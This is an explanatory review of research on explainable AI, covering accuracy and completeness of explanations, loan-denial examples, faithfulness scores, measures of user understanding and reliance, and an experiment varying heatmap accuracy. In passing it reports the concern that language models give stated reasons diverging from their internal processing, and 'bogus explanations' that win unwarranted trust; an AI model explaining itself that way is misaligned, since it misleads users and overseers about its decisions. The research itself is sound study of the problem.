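# Accurate, inaccurate, complete and partial explanations of AI systems: their effect on what users understand

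## What makes an explanation of an AI system accurate or complete?

Many AI systems give a reason with their output. A lender's scoring model lists the factors that counted against an applicant, a program that classifies brain scans highlights the parts of the image that mattered most to its diagnosis, and a chatbot adds a paragraph on why its answer is right. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that designs and tests such explanations. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, trace the field to the expert systems of the 1970s, whose explanations were mostly logical rationales. It revived when machine learning produced systems that make consequential decisions and are hard to understand.

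Today's models are usually too complex to describe in full. Common explanation methods approximate a trained model with a simpler one, which can misstate what the model did or leave part of it out. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the people who read these explanations cannot check them. Experimenters have therefore deliberately made explanations worse in controlled ways and tested what readers understand and whether they follow the AI. Comparing the results requires care because "correct", "faithful" and "complete" each have several meanings in this literature.

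### The output, the model and the subject matter

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, in *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, print an example from a system that names birds in photographs. The system correctly names a Cerulean Warbler and adds that the bird is small, with a white belly and a grey head, a description that the researchers mark as incorrect. Three things are open to checking here:

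- the output, also called the AI's advice: is the bird a Cerulean Warbler?
- the claim about the subject matter: does the bird have a grey head?
- the claim about the model: did the system choose the name because of a grey head?

Anyone with the photograph and a good field guide can check whether the name and the description are correct, but not whether the claim about the model is.

An explanation is accurate if its statements about how the model reached its output are true. Researchers also call such an explanation faithful, sound, correct or high-fidelity. An explanation is factually correct if its statements about the subject matter are true, whether or not the model used that information.

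An explanation can describe a model accurately and still seem wrong to an expert. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) uses a public set of brain scans with a known flaw. Earlier research showed that the type of tumour is predictable from parts of the image outside the tumour, partly because of how the slices representing each patient were chosen. If a model had learned that shortcut, an accurate explanation would highlight areas outside the tumour, and a radiologist would call it wrong. A heatmap centred on the tumour would satisfy the radiologist but misdescribe the model. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues warn in *Explaining the Unexplainable* that explaining a system's incorrect behaviour can also mislead users. Even a true account of how a model reached a false conclusion gives users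 reasons to believe that conclusion.

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to its reader, and a plausible explanation may be accurate, factually correct, both or neither. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, proposed the term "bogus explanations" for those with low faithfulness and high plausibility, which a designer could use to win unwarranted trust in the system.

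Much of the experimental work on "incorrect explanations" varies whether the explanation is right about the subject, without examining whether it is right about the model. Morrison et al. (2023) showed each participant twelve birds, three for each combination of a right or wrong name with a right or wrong explanation. The wrong explanations did not fit the bird in the photograph. Cabitza et al. (2024) paired accurate advice on logic puzzles with misleading explanations. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a chest X-ray study with 85 clinical participants, also compared factually correct explanations with incorrect ones. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had people classify buildings by architectural style, sometimes with incorrect explanations alongside correct advice. Their review of the field lists the bird, puzzle and X-ray studies in a column headed "incorrect AI explanations",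 along with a 2019 experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues on offensive tweets, which instead varied how faithful the explanation was to the model.

Spitzer and colleagues motivate their study partly by the concern that language models can give inaccurate explanations, with stated reasons that diverge from their internal processing. But they measured how well participants could afterwards classify buildings on their own, which depends on what the participants believed about architecture. A person who reads a false description of a bird and then does worse at naming birds has learned something false about birds, and may or may not also have formed a false picture of the model. Baer and colleagues raise the related objection that the bird, puzzle and architecture experiments measured how well person and AI performed together, so their effects could come from changes in trust or reliance rather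 than comprehension.

### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes an explanation's soundness from its completeness. The terms come from formal logic, where a deductive system is sound if every statement it can produce is true, and complete if it can produce every true statement. An explanation is sound to the extent that each of its components describes the underlying system truthfully ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system ("the whole truth"). Soundness in this sense is accuracy. An explanation that covers only some of what bears on the output is partial, but may still be accurate throughout.

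A designer can reduce an explanation's soundness without changing its completeness, or the reverse. If a model adds up weighted features but its explanation presents it as a few if-then rules, the explanation is less sound, because the model does not compute those rules. If a music recommender draws on the tastes of fifteen similar listeners but shows the user only five of them, the explanation is less complete, though everything in it is true. Kulesza and colleagues varied both properties in this way in a small study of a music recommender.

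The two definitions correspond closely to precision and recall, the standard measures for search engines and classifiers. Let D be the set of factors that drove an output and E the set of factors that the explanation names:

precision = (number of factors in both E and D) / (number in E)

recall = (number of factors in both E and D) / (number in D)

An explanation's accuracy can be measured by precision, the share of the factors it names that drove the output. Its completeness can be measured by recall, the share of the driving factors that it names. Either is easy to maximise at the expense of the other. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a bad explanation that cites all available features although most had no impact on the decision, which gives it full recall but poor precision. An explanation that names only one of the twenty factors that drove an output, and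 nothing else, has full precision but a recall of 5%.

Counting the factors an explanation names is too lenient in one respect, because an explanation can name a real factor but get its direction wrong. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that her income hurt her application when it helped. It is safer to count statements and check whether each is true of the model. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests calling an explanation directly misleading if it recommends changing the wrong feature, or changing a feature in the wrong direction, and indirectly misleading if it leads the reader to false conclusions about other features. An accurate explanation avoids directly misleading the reader, but it can still mislead indirectly if the reader assumes that the factors it omits had no effect.

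### A declined loan

Suppose a lender adds up points for five facts about an applicant and approves the loan if the total reaches 0. One applicant's debt contributes −30 points, her missed payments −20, her income +15, her employment +10 and her postcode −5. The total is −30, so the lender declines. A feature attribution is a list like this one, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap.

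Because this model only adds, the five numbers fully describe how it made the decision. They add up to 80 points if we ignore their signs. We can measure an explanation's coverage as the share of those 80 points that its true statements account for.

| Explanation | What the applicant reads | True statements | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | Your debt cost you 30 points and your missed payments 20. Your income earned you 15 and your employment 10. Your postcode cost you 5. | 5 of 5 | 80 of 80 (100%) |
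| Accurate and partial | Your debt cost you 30 points and your missed payments 20. | 2 of 2 | 50 of 80 (62.5%) |
| Inaccurate but full-length | Your debt cost you 30 points and your missed payments 20. Your income earned you 15 and your employment 10. Your short credit history cost you 5. | 4 of 5 | 75 of 80 (93.75%) |
| Inaccurate and partial | Your income and your short credit history cost you points. | 0 of 2 | 0 of 80 (0%) |

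The full-length explanation with the invented credit history is as long as the true one, and its numbers also add up to −30, so an applicant who checked the arithmetic would find no error. In work on feature attribution, "completeness" is also the name of a rule that the attributions must sum to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for some reference input. This is written Σφᵢ = f(x) − f(x′), where φᵢ is the score of feature i, x the input and x′ the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that evaluators also use the rule to test faithfulness, and that methods built to satisfy it pass trivially. The explanation with the invented credit history passes too. The sum can be correct with any number of false entries, and a correct sum is not evidence that an explanation is complete in Kulesza's sense.

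An explanation that leaves out only the postcode contains four true statements and covers 75 of the 80 points, or 93.75%, against 62.5% for the explanation that names only debt and missed payments. By that measure it is much better, but it omits the factor that the applicant would most want to contest. Debt and missed payments are her own financial record, whereas a postcode describes where she lives and can stand in for characteristics, such as ethnicity, that a lender may not use. The extra 31 percentage points of coverage do not help her discover that the postcode was used. The lender could reply that without the postcode her total would have been −25, so she would have been declined anyway. That is true for her, but an applicant with a total of −3 would not have been declined without the postcode. Neither applicant can tell whether the postcode changed her decision unless the explanation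 mentions it.

United States law requires explanations of credit denials to be fully accurate but only partly complete. A creditor that turns down an applicant must send a notice with the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that, under the official interpretation of the rule, the notice must include every principal reason and cite only factors the creditor actually scored. It need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice with the invented credit history would break this rule. One that named only debt and missed payments would probably satisfy it, even without mentioning the postcode. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that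 guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation still stand, and a 2026 revision of the regulation kept the notice requirement.

### Explaining one decision and explaining the system

Every explanation in the table is outcome-focused, meaning that it concerns why the system produced a particular output. Counterfactual explanations, which name a change to the input that would have changed the output, are also outcome-focused. With no penalty for debt, the applicant's total would have been 0, so "with no debt, you would have been approved" is accurate. A counterfactual that reduces the debt penalty to 15 points and the penalty for missed payments to 5 is also accurate. Clearing only the missed payments would have left her at −10, so it would be inaccurate to tell her that this would have led to approval. A decision often has many true counterfactuals, and each of them is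 partial. Neither of the true ones here reveals that her postcode affected her total.

A model-focused explanation describes how the system works across cases, including its inputs, rules, weights or training data. The lender could give one by publishing the full list of facts it scores, the points for each and the threshold. Suppose the lender also deducts 40 points for a past bankruptcy. This applicant has never been bankrupt, so her five contributions are a complete explanation of the lender's decision about her but only a partial explanation of the model. Kulesza and colleagues' definition refers to the whole underlying system, so it fits model-focused explanations most directly. A sensible standard for a complete outcome-focused explanation is that it includes everything that affected the output in question.

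The labels "model-focused" and "outcome-focused" are not standard. Computer scientists more often write of "global" and "local" explanations, which correspond well to these two labels. As Mueller and colleagues describe the terms, a global explanation covers how a system works, and a local explanation, which some authors call a justification, covers why it made a particular decision. They add that people often build a global understanding from a mixture of global and local material, so the label describes an explanation's content and does not determine what a reader learns from it.

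*Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), an Alan Turing Institute workbook based on the institute's guidance with the UK's data protection regulator, divides explanations into process-based and outcome-based. These categories match model-focused and outcome-focused explanations less closely. A process-based explanation demonstrates good governance in the design and use of a system, for example by describing the steps its makers took to keep it fair, and need not mention weights or rules. An outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a specific decision, as an outcome-focused one does, but it also includes how the model's variables and rules turn inputs into outputs, much of which would count as model-focused.

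### Scoring accuracy without people

Nobody has a list of true contributions for a neural network like the one for the lender. Researchers therefore estimate accuracy by computation, mostly in one of two ways. They either remove the features that an explanation marks as important and see how the output changes, or measure how much the marked region overlaps with a region known to matter.

DeYoung and colleagues defined two widely used removal scores in 2020, for models that classify text. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output it gave, and R the set of features that the explanation marks:

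comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing important features should make the score fall a long way, and low sufficiency, because those features alone should keep the score up. In a model that only adds, like the lender's, the two measures always agree on which explanation is better, but they can disagree when factors interact. For example, another lender might add 40 points towards refusal if an applicant has high debt, missed payments or both, and 10 points for recent credit applications. An applicant with all three has 50 points. If an explanation names only debt, its comprehensiveness is 0, because the missed payments still trigger the penalty when debt is removed. Its sufficiency is 10, because debt alone yields 40 of the 50 points. An explanation that names only the recent applications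 has a comprehensiveness of 10, which is better, but a sufficiency of 40, which is worse.

Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals are general. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third score, infidelity, can each rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from the others. Infidelity compares the changes in output that an attribution predicts with the changes that occur when the input is altered. They argue that the rankings differ because the scores test different claims. Marking a set of features might mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the marking alone does not settle which. On this view, no single score is the correct one, so an evaluator has to decide what the explanation is for and defend a score that suits that use.

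The reasons listed in a loan notice can depend on how the explanation method handles interactions between factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present, while late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo splits the joint effect evenly, 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors alone would remove the whole 4. If the figure for credit use were an error in the applicant's file, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail when two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing one would leave the penalty in place, so neither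 would be counted. Measuring an explanation's precision and recall requires a settled set of driving factors, and for models with interactions, that set depends partly on the choice of method.

Some disagreement between scores comes from flaws in the scores themselves. Removing part of an input produces something unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with holes in it, and the model's output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, makes this criticism and reports that Poppi and colleagues built a bizarrely incorrect heatmap method, Fake-CAM, that outperforms leading methods on existing scores. It is hard to think of a purpose that such a score would suit, so Shanklin's argument cannot account for every conflict in the literature. Baer and colleagues add that removal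 scores measure a blend of accuracy, completeness and compactness, which makes it hard to tell what a better score reflects.

Overlap scores don't require removing parts of the input, but they need a true region to compare the heatmap with. Akter and colleagues approximated this region with radiologists' outlines of the tumour in 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. They compared an ordinary model with one trained to give consistent heatmaps when an image is flipped or cropped. This training raised the share of scans in which the hottest point of the heatmap lay inside the tumour from 27.24% to 36.02%, and the share of total heat inside the tumour from 11.17% to 18.01%. Of the three removal-style scores, one improved from 0.73 to 0.78, one worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and one stayed at 0.57. Those shifts are about as large as the variation between subsets of the patients, and the study used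 only one dataset and one type of network, so the safest conclusion is that the heatmaps moved towards the tumour but did not clearly become more accurate. For pituitary tumours, both models were right more than 94% of the time, but the hottest point fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of scans.

The overlap between a heatmap and a radiologist's outline of a tumour shows how well the heatmap marks the tumour. It measures the heatmap's accuracy as an explanation only if the model relies on the tumour. Researchers can get closer to measuring that accuracy by generating artificial data in which they plant the feature that separates the classes, but Baer and colleagues caution that even a model that classifies such data accurately may rely on something else. In their experiment, they simulated the classifier as well as the data, so they could set the accuracy of each explanation at a known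 level before participants saw it.

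## How do researchers measure what a user has understood?

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. They separate objective understanding, which participants demonstrate on a task, from subjective understanding, which participants report. Explanations usually raised subjective understanding but had mixed effects on objective understanding, so a study's conclusion can depend on which one the researchers measured.

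### Predicting the AI's output

A person's mental model of an AI is their internal picture of how it works, which they use to predict it. Forward simulation tests that picture directly by asking participants to predict the AI's output on new cases. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) used such a test with a model that estimates a borrower's risk of default. Six questions asked which of five bands the AI's estimate fell in, from 0–20% up to 81–100%. Two more asked which of three applications the AI rated as most or least risky. Random guessing would get an average of 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.87 of the eight right. Forty participants supervised by a researcher averaged 2.85, and 107 unsupervised online participants averaged 2.66. Both groups beat chance, but by only 16% and 13% of the difference between chance and a perfect score.

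Random guessing is too low a bar when the AI is usually right, because someone who knows the subject can predict most of its answers by answering the questions themselves. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked 183 people to predict whether a simulated AI would judge a plate of food to be above a given percentage of fat. They told participants the true fat content, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so a participant who ignored the explanations and always predicted the correct answer would have scored 75%. Participants averaged 64% overall, but only about 40% where the AI's explanation was incorrect, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. A single total score hides how people do on the cases where the AI errs, which are the most informative.

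Marking predictions as right or wrong also discards how wrong they were. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, compared two versions of the explanations for an AI that plays an expanded form of tic-tac-toe. Each of 69 participants predicted 17 of its moves. The AI estimates its chances of winning and of losing after each possible move, and the move's score is the difference between them. The researchers graded each prediction as follows:

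prediction error = |score of the AI's chosen move − score of the predicted move|

Under the graded measure, if the AI chooses a move scored 60, predicting a move scored 58 gives an error of 2, and predicting one scored −20 gives an error of 80. Right-or-wrong marking counts both predictions as equally wrong. The two versions differed visibly on one of the 17 predictions under right-or-wrong marking and on six under the graded measure.

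The same experiment showed another weakness of prediction tests. One version of the explanations listed the AI's five best options at its previous move, and participants often picked their prediction from that list. These predictions were right when the game continued as before and wrong when the latest move had changed the course of the game. A correct prediction may therefore show only that the participant copied from the explanation.

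Rong and colleagues also cite Lipton's argument that forward simulation is a reasonable measure only for models simple enough for a person to simulate. With a very complex model, people might score near chance whether the explanation they read was good or bad.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Some tests ask participants how changing one input would affect the output, or which changes would produce a particular output. These questions identify participants who can predict the output from a pattern but don't know what causes it. For example, the lender from the previous section scores debt but not the length of a credit history. If applicants with heavy debt also tend to have short histories, a participant who thinks short histories cause refusals will predict most refusals correctly, but will wrongly expect a longer history to help.

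The choice of case determines what such a question can detect. If an experimenter asks whether a different postcode would have changed the decision on the applicant with a total of −30, participants will correctly answer no whether or not they know about the postcode penalty. If the question is about an applicant with a total of −3, those who know about the penalty will answer differently from those who don't.

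### Describing the system

Researchers can also ask participants to explain in their own words how the AI works. Hamid and colleagues collected written comments and scored them against a rubric. Free description can reveal beliefs that prepared questions would miss. Chromik and colleagues heard participants form rules such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" from a few cases, while missing that another feature, such as gender, also had an effect. But the score depends partly on how well people write and on how the rubric treats vague answers. Some people can also predict a system's output better than they can describe how it works.

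Prepared questions are easier to mark, provided that the researchers know the right answers, which technical documentation may not supply. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) studied WordBot, an AI that gives one-word hints in a guessing game. WordBot could draw on a database with rich information about Paris, but its hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". So the researchers based their answer key on how WordBot behaved in actual games as well as on its design.

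They then had 89 people play five or ten rounds online and rate statements about WordBot. WordBot does not remember earlier rounds and rarely adjusts its hints to a player's wrong guesses. Players who won less often were more inclined to believe that it remembered (an average rating of 4.4, against 3.6 for those who won more) and that it adjusted (4.6 against 3.9). Playing ten rounds instead of five made no significant difference to the ratings. The study does not show whether a better mental model helped people win or winning helped them form one. Prepared questions can also introduce ideas people did not already have, since someone who had never wondered about WordBot's memory still had to give a rating.

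### Doing the task without the AI

Another approach is to take the AI away and see how well participants do the task alone, as Spitzer and colleagues did in their architecture experiment. This is the right test for students and trainees, because it shows whether the explanations taught them anything about the subject that they retain without the AI. It is a poor test of what someone knows about the AI itself. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, for example, the AI once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A participant who learned to expect that mistake would understand the AI better, but would be no better at judging how much fat churros contain.

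Performance with the AI present cannot replace this test. In a second experiment, Buçinca and colleagues had people judge the plates themselves. Participants were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. They may have learned something about food, or they may have just followed better-supported advice. Only a later round without the AI could show which.

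### Three mental models behind one score

In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) distinguish between a user's mental models of the subject matter, the AI and the explanation method. In the lender example, these are the user's beliefs about who repays loans, how the lender's system scores applicants, and what the numbers or colours in its explanations mean.

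A participant's prediction can draw on her beliefs about the subject, her understanding of the AI and her understanding of the explanation method. Chromik and colleagues' participants saw a table of loan applications in which red shading marked facts that raised the AI's estimate of risk and blue shading marked facts that lowered it. The amounts were relative to an average risk of 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points. A participant might predict a low risk for a similar applicant for any of three reasons. She might believe that parents are responsible borrowers, she might have noticed that this AI gives lower estimates to applicants with dependants, or she might have misread the 7 as the applicant's total risk.

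Ratings can also be hard to interpret. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments with 349 people on an AI that reads handwritten digits. When the AI explained its answers by showing similar examples, participants rated its mistakes as more correct. If the AI reads a 4 as a 9 and shows some similar-looking 9s, a participant may decide that the digit could be a 9, or may still see a 4 but find the mistake understandable. The participant may also take the examples as proof that the AI checked its answer, although an explanation method can select them after the AI has decided.

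Researchers can design studies that partly separate people's understanding of the subject, the explanation and the model. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) used familiar numerals and those of Kannada, an Indian script, so that participants' knowledge of the subject varied while the kind of task and explanation stayed the same. Rong and colleagues describe studies that test whether people understand the explanation, separately from the model. Without such checks, a low score could result from an inaccurate explanation or from people misreading an accurate one.

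### Measuring reliance

Reliance concerns what people do with the AI's advice. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is underreliance. To measure both, researchers ask for the person's answer before showing the advice and again afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues defined two measures for this design, which Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, applied to bird identification:

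relative AI reliance = (cases where the person switched to the AI's answer) / (cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right)

relative self-reliance = (cases where the person kept their answer) / (cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong)

Both measures are proportions, so they run from 0 to 1. Suppose Anna works through 100 cases. Her first answer and the AI's are both right in 30 cases and both wrong in 10. In 40 cases her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, and she switches to the AI's answer in 28, so her relative AI reliance is 28/40 = 0.70. In the other 20 her first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 8, so her relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40. If she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with her or both are wrong, she ends with 30 + 28 + 8 = 66 correct answers. The table compares her with three other people on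 the same cases.

| Person | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 28/40 = 0.70 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 66% |
| Ben | 20/40 = 0.50 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 66% |
| Always follows the AI | 1.00 | 0.00 | 70% |
| Never follows the AI | 0.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

Anna and Ben are equally accurate, but when the AI contradicts a correct answer, Anna gives it up 60% of the time and Ben 20%. Anna switches almost as often when the AI is wrong (60%) as when it is right (70%), so she barely distinguishes good advice from bad. The two scores would add up to about 1 for someone who switched at random, and they add up to 1.10 for Anna and 1.30 for Ben. Both have lower final accuracy than the person who follows everything, because this AI happens to be right more often than they are. With a worse AI, Ben would do much better than Anna.

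Explanations can move the two measures in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was 0.3–32.9% higher with explanations that included examples than with feature-based ones, while relative self-reliance was 1.0–24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. The ranges are wide and the comparison groups differ, but the results are consistent with examples making people more willing to follow advice whether or not it was right. A combined score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The study found no evidence that explanations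 helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Neither measure covers cases where the person and the AI are initially both right or both wrong. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) marks those cases as not applicable. Asking for a first answer can also change the behaviour under study. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to decide for themselves before seeing the recommendation. People who see the advice straight away, as they do in ordinary use, may rely on it more.

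Asking people how much they rely on an AI avoids this problem but is a weak substitute for observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between self-reported reliance and how often participants followed the advice was r = 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

### Feeling that one understands

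The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask users how much they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." But users can interpret the statement differently. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know how to connect it, not to learn about radio waves. Likewise, a user who gives the statement a high rating may mean that she knows how to use the AI.

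People also overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and named it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

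The fall in ratings does not show exactly which gaps a person has found in their understanding. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding, so part of the fall may be a general loss of confidence. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion comes partly from people believing they "know" whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. If so, readers could feel that they understand a model before they have worked anything out, because its explanation is still on the screen.

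Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to AI. Their model combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each applicant. Participants explored the shaded table for up to ten minutes, wrote 50–100 words on how the AI worked, took the eight-question test and then saw their results. They rated their understanding at every stage on a 7-point scale. A rating of 4 meant they knew the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant they also knew the size of the features' effects and how the features interact.

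| Average rating | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the AI's estimates | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account of the AI | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online participants lowered their rating of their own understanding. In the supervised group, writing an account lowered the average rating even before participants saw their results. Online participants spent 3.8 minutes exploring the table, compared with 9.8 minutes for the supervised group. Their ratings hardly changed until they saw their results, then fell below the ratings they had given before seeing any explanation.

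The low test scores alone do not prove overconfidence, because someone who claims a 4 claims to know which features matter most, and could be right about that but still fail to place the AI's estimate in the correct band. Participants' revisions to their own ratings are better evidence, although a disappointing score would discourage almost anyone. The experiment shows that people felt they understood more than they could demonstrate. Because no comparison group took the test without having seen explanations, it does not show how much of that feeling the explanations caused, or whether they produced the above-chance scores, which might reflect common sense about lending.

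### Understanding an explanation and using it

Buçinca and colleagues asked whether tests of understanding predict how people make decisions with an AI. They call forward simulation a proxy task because it stands in for the task people would actually use the AI for. Both experiments used the same 24 food images and two kinds of explanation, which were either four photographs of plates that the AI identified as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, accuracy was 64% with either explanation. Participants trusted the AI that showed photographs slightly more (3.55 against 3.40 on a 5-point scale), and 62% said they would prefer to use it.

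The preference reversed when people made the decisions themselves. Of the 102 participants in that experiment, 65 saw both kinds of explanation, and 63% of those 65 preferred the AI that listed ingredients. They also trusted it more (3.68 against 3.44). But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with ingredient lists. They rated their understanding of the recommendations no differently for the two kinds. None of these three measures would have led a designer to choose photographs, even though photographs helped people catch more of the AI's errors. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

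The researchers suggest that the reversal occurred because forward simulation forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding, and people making decisions may have avoided that effort. A third study offers some support. Eleven people made the same decisions in person while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. The group was small and mostly graduate students, and the researchers did not measure attention directly. The 15-point gap in catching errors is also less certain than it might seem from the number of participants, because each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation.

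## How much does understanding fall as explanations become less accurate?

Developers of explanation methods compete on accuracy scores, assuming that people understand a model better when its explanations are more accurate. To test this, Baer and colleagues set the accuracy of explanations at four levels and measured how well 200 people could predict an AI's outputs. People predicted best with fully accurate explanations and did barely better than guessing when accuracy was 70% or lower. But fewer than half of the people predicted well even with fully accurate explanations.

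### An experiment with accuracy under control

Each participant looked at a series of curves and predicted whether an AI would label each one Class A or Class B. To make each curve, the researchers started with a random walk, a line of 200 points that wanders up and down by chance, and added either a peak or a valley to 30 consecutive points at a random position. An added peak made the curve Class A, and an added valley made it Class B. The random walk has peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one does not stand out.

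A heatmap over the curve marked the points on which the AI had supposedly based its label. The researchers had simulated the AI and assigned the labels themselves, so they knew exactly which 30 points mattered. One group saw heatmaps that covered those points. For three other groups, the researchers slid the heatmap left or right until it overlapped the true region by 85%, 70% or 55%. They kept the colours, noise and smoothness the same in all four groups so that participants could not judge a heatmap's accuracy from its appearance.

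Participants first predicted the labels of 20 training curves and learned the AI's label after each one. They then predicted the labels of 20 test curves without feedback, and their score on this test measured their understanding. Guessing would score 50% on average. Even someone who knew the rule may not have been able to get a perfect score, because the random walk sometimes masks the added peak or valley.

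Prior knowledge did not help participants in this task, because the axes had no labels and participants had no existing beliefs about what makes a curve Class A. They also could not tell the class from the heatmap alone, because its position was unrelated to the class and its colours looked the same over a peak as over a valley. They had to look at the highlighted part of the curve and learn from the feedback which shapes went with which label.

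Sliding the heatmap lowers completeness as well as accuracy. At 70% accuracy, it misses nine of the 30 points that mattered and highlights nine neighbouring points that had no effect, so its precision and recall are both 70%. The experiment therefore cannot show how much harm came from highlighting the wrong points and how much from omitting the right ones.

### How much prediction suffered

The table gives the results for each group. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the group's average.

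| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Average score | Standard deviation | Named the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

If a test detects no drop in scores between two groups, the explanations' accuracy may have had no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. For each comparison, Baer and colleagues therefore tested whether scores fell at all, and used a non-inferiority test to check whether the data rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more (two extra errors in 20 predictions).

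| Change in accuracy | Estimated loss in score | 95% confidence interval | Loss detected? | Loss of 10 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 points | −1.7 to 14.8 | No | No |
| 100% to 70% | 14.6 points | 7.0 to 22.2 | Yes | No |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 points | 9.0 to 24.0 | Yes | No |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 points | 1.9 to 14.2 | Yes | No |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 points | −3.2 to 7.0 | No | Yes |

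The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive, since the true effect could be anything from a loss of nearly 15 points to a slight gain. The researchers describe a loss as "meaningful" if they detected it and could not rule out that it reached 10 points. By that definition, the losses at 70% and 55% were meaningful, and so was the loss from 85% to 70%, although it could be as small as 1.9 points. They detected no further loss between 70% and 55% and could rule out a large one.

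A bigger study might have settled whether 85% accuracy is good enough. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but scores in the fully accurate group varied much more. With the variation they observed, a study would need about 125 people per group, rather than 51, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 6.6 points.

### Two kinds of participant behind one average

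Scores in the fully accurate group clustered at two levels, one high and one near chance, so the group's 69% average does not mean that the typical participant had half-learned the rule. Of the 51 people, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly and 28 did not. If the 23 had averaged 90% and the 28 had averaged 52%, the group average would have been 69%.

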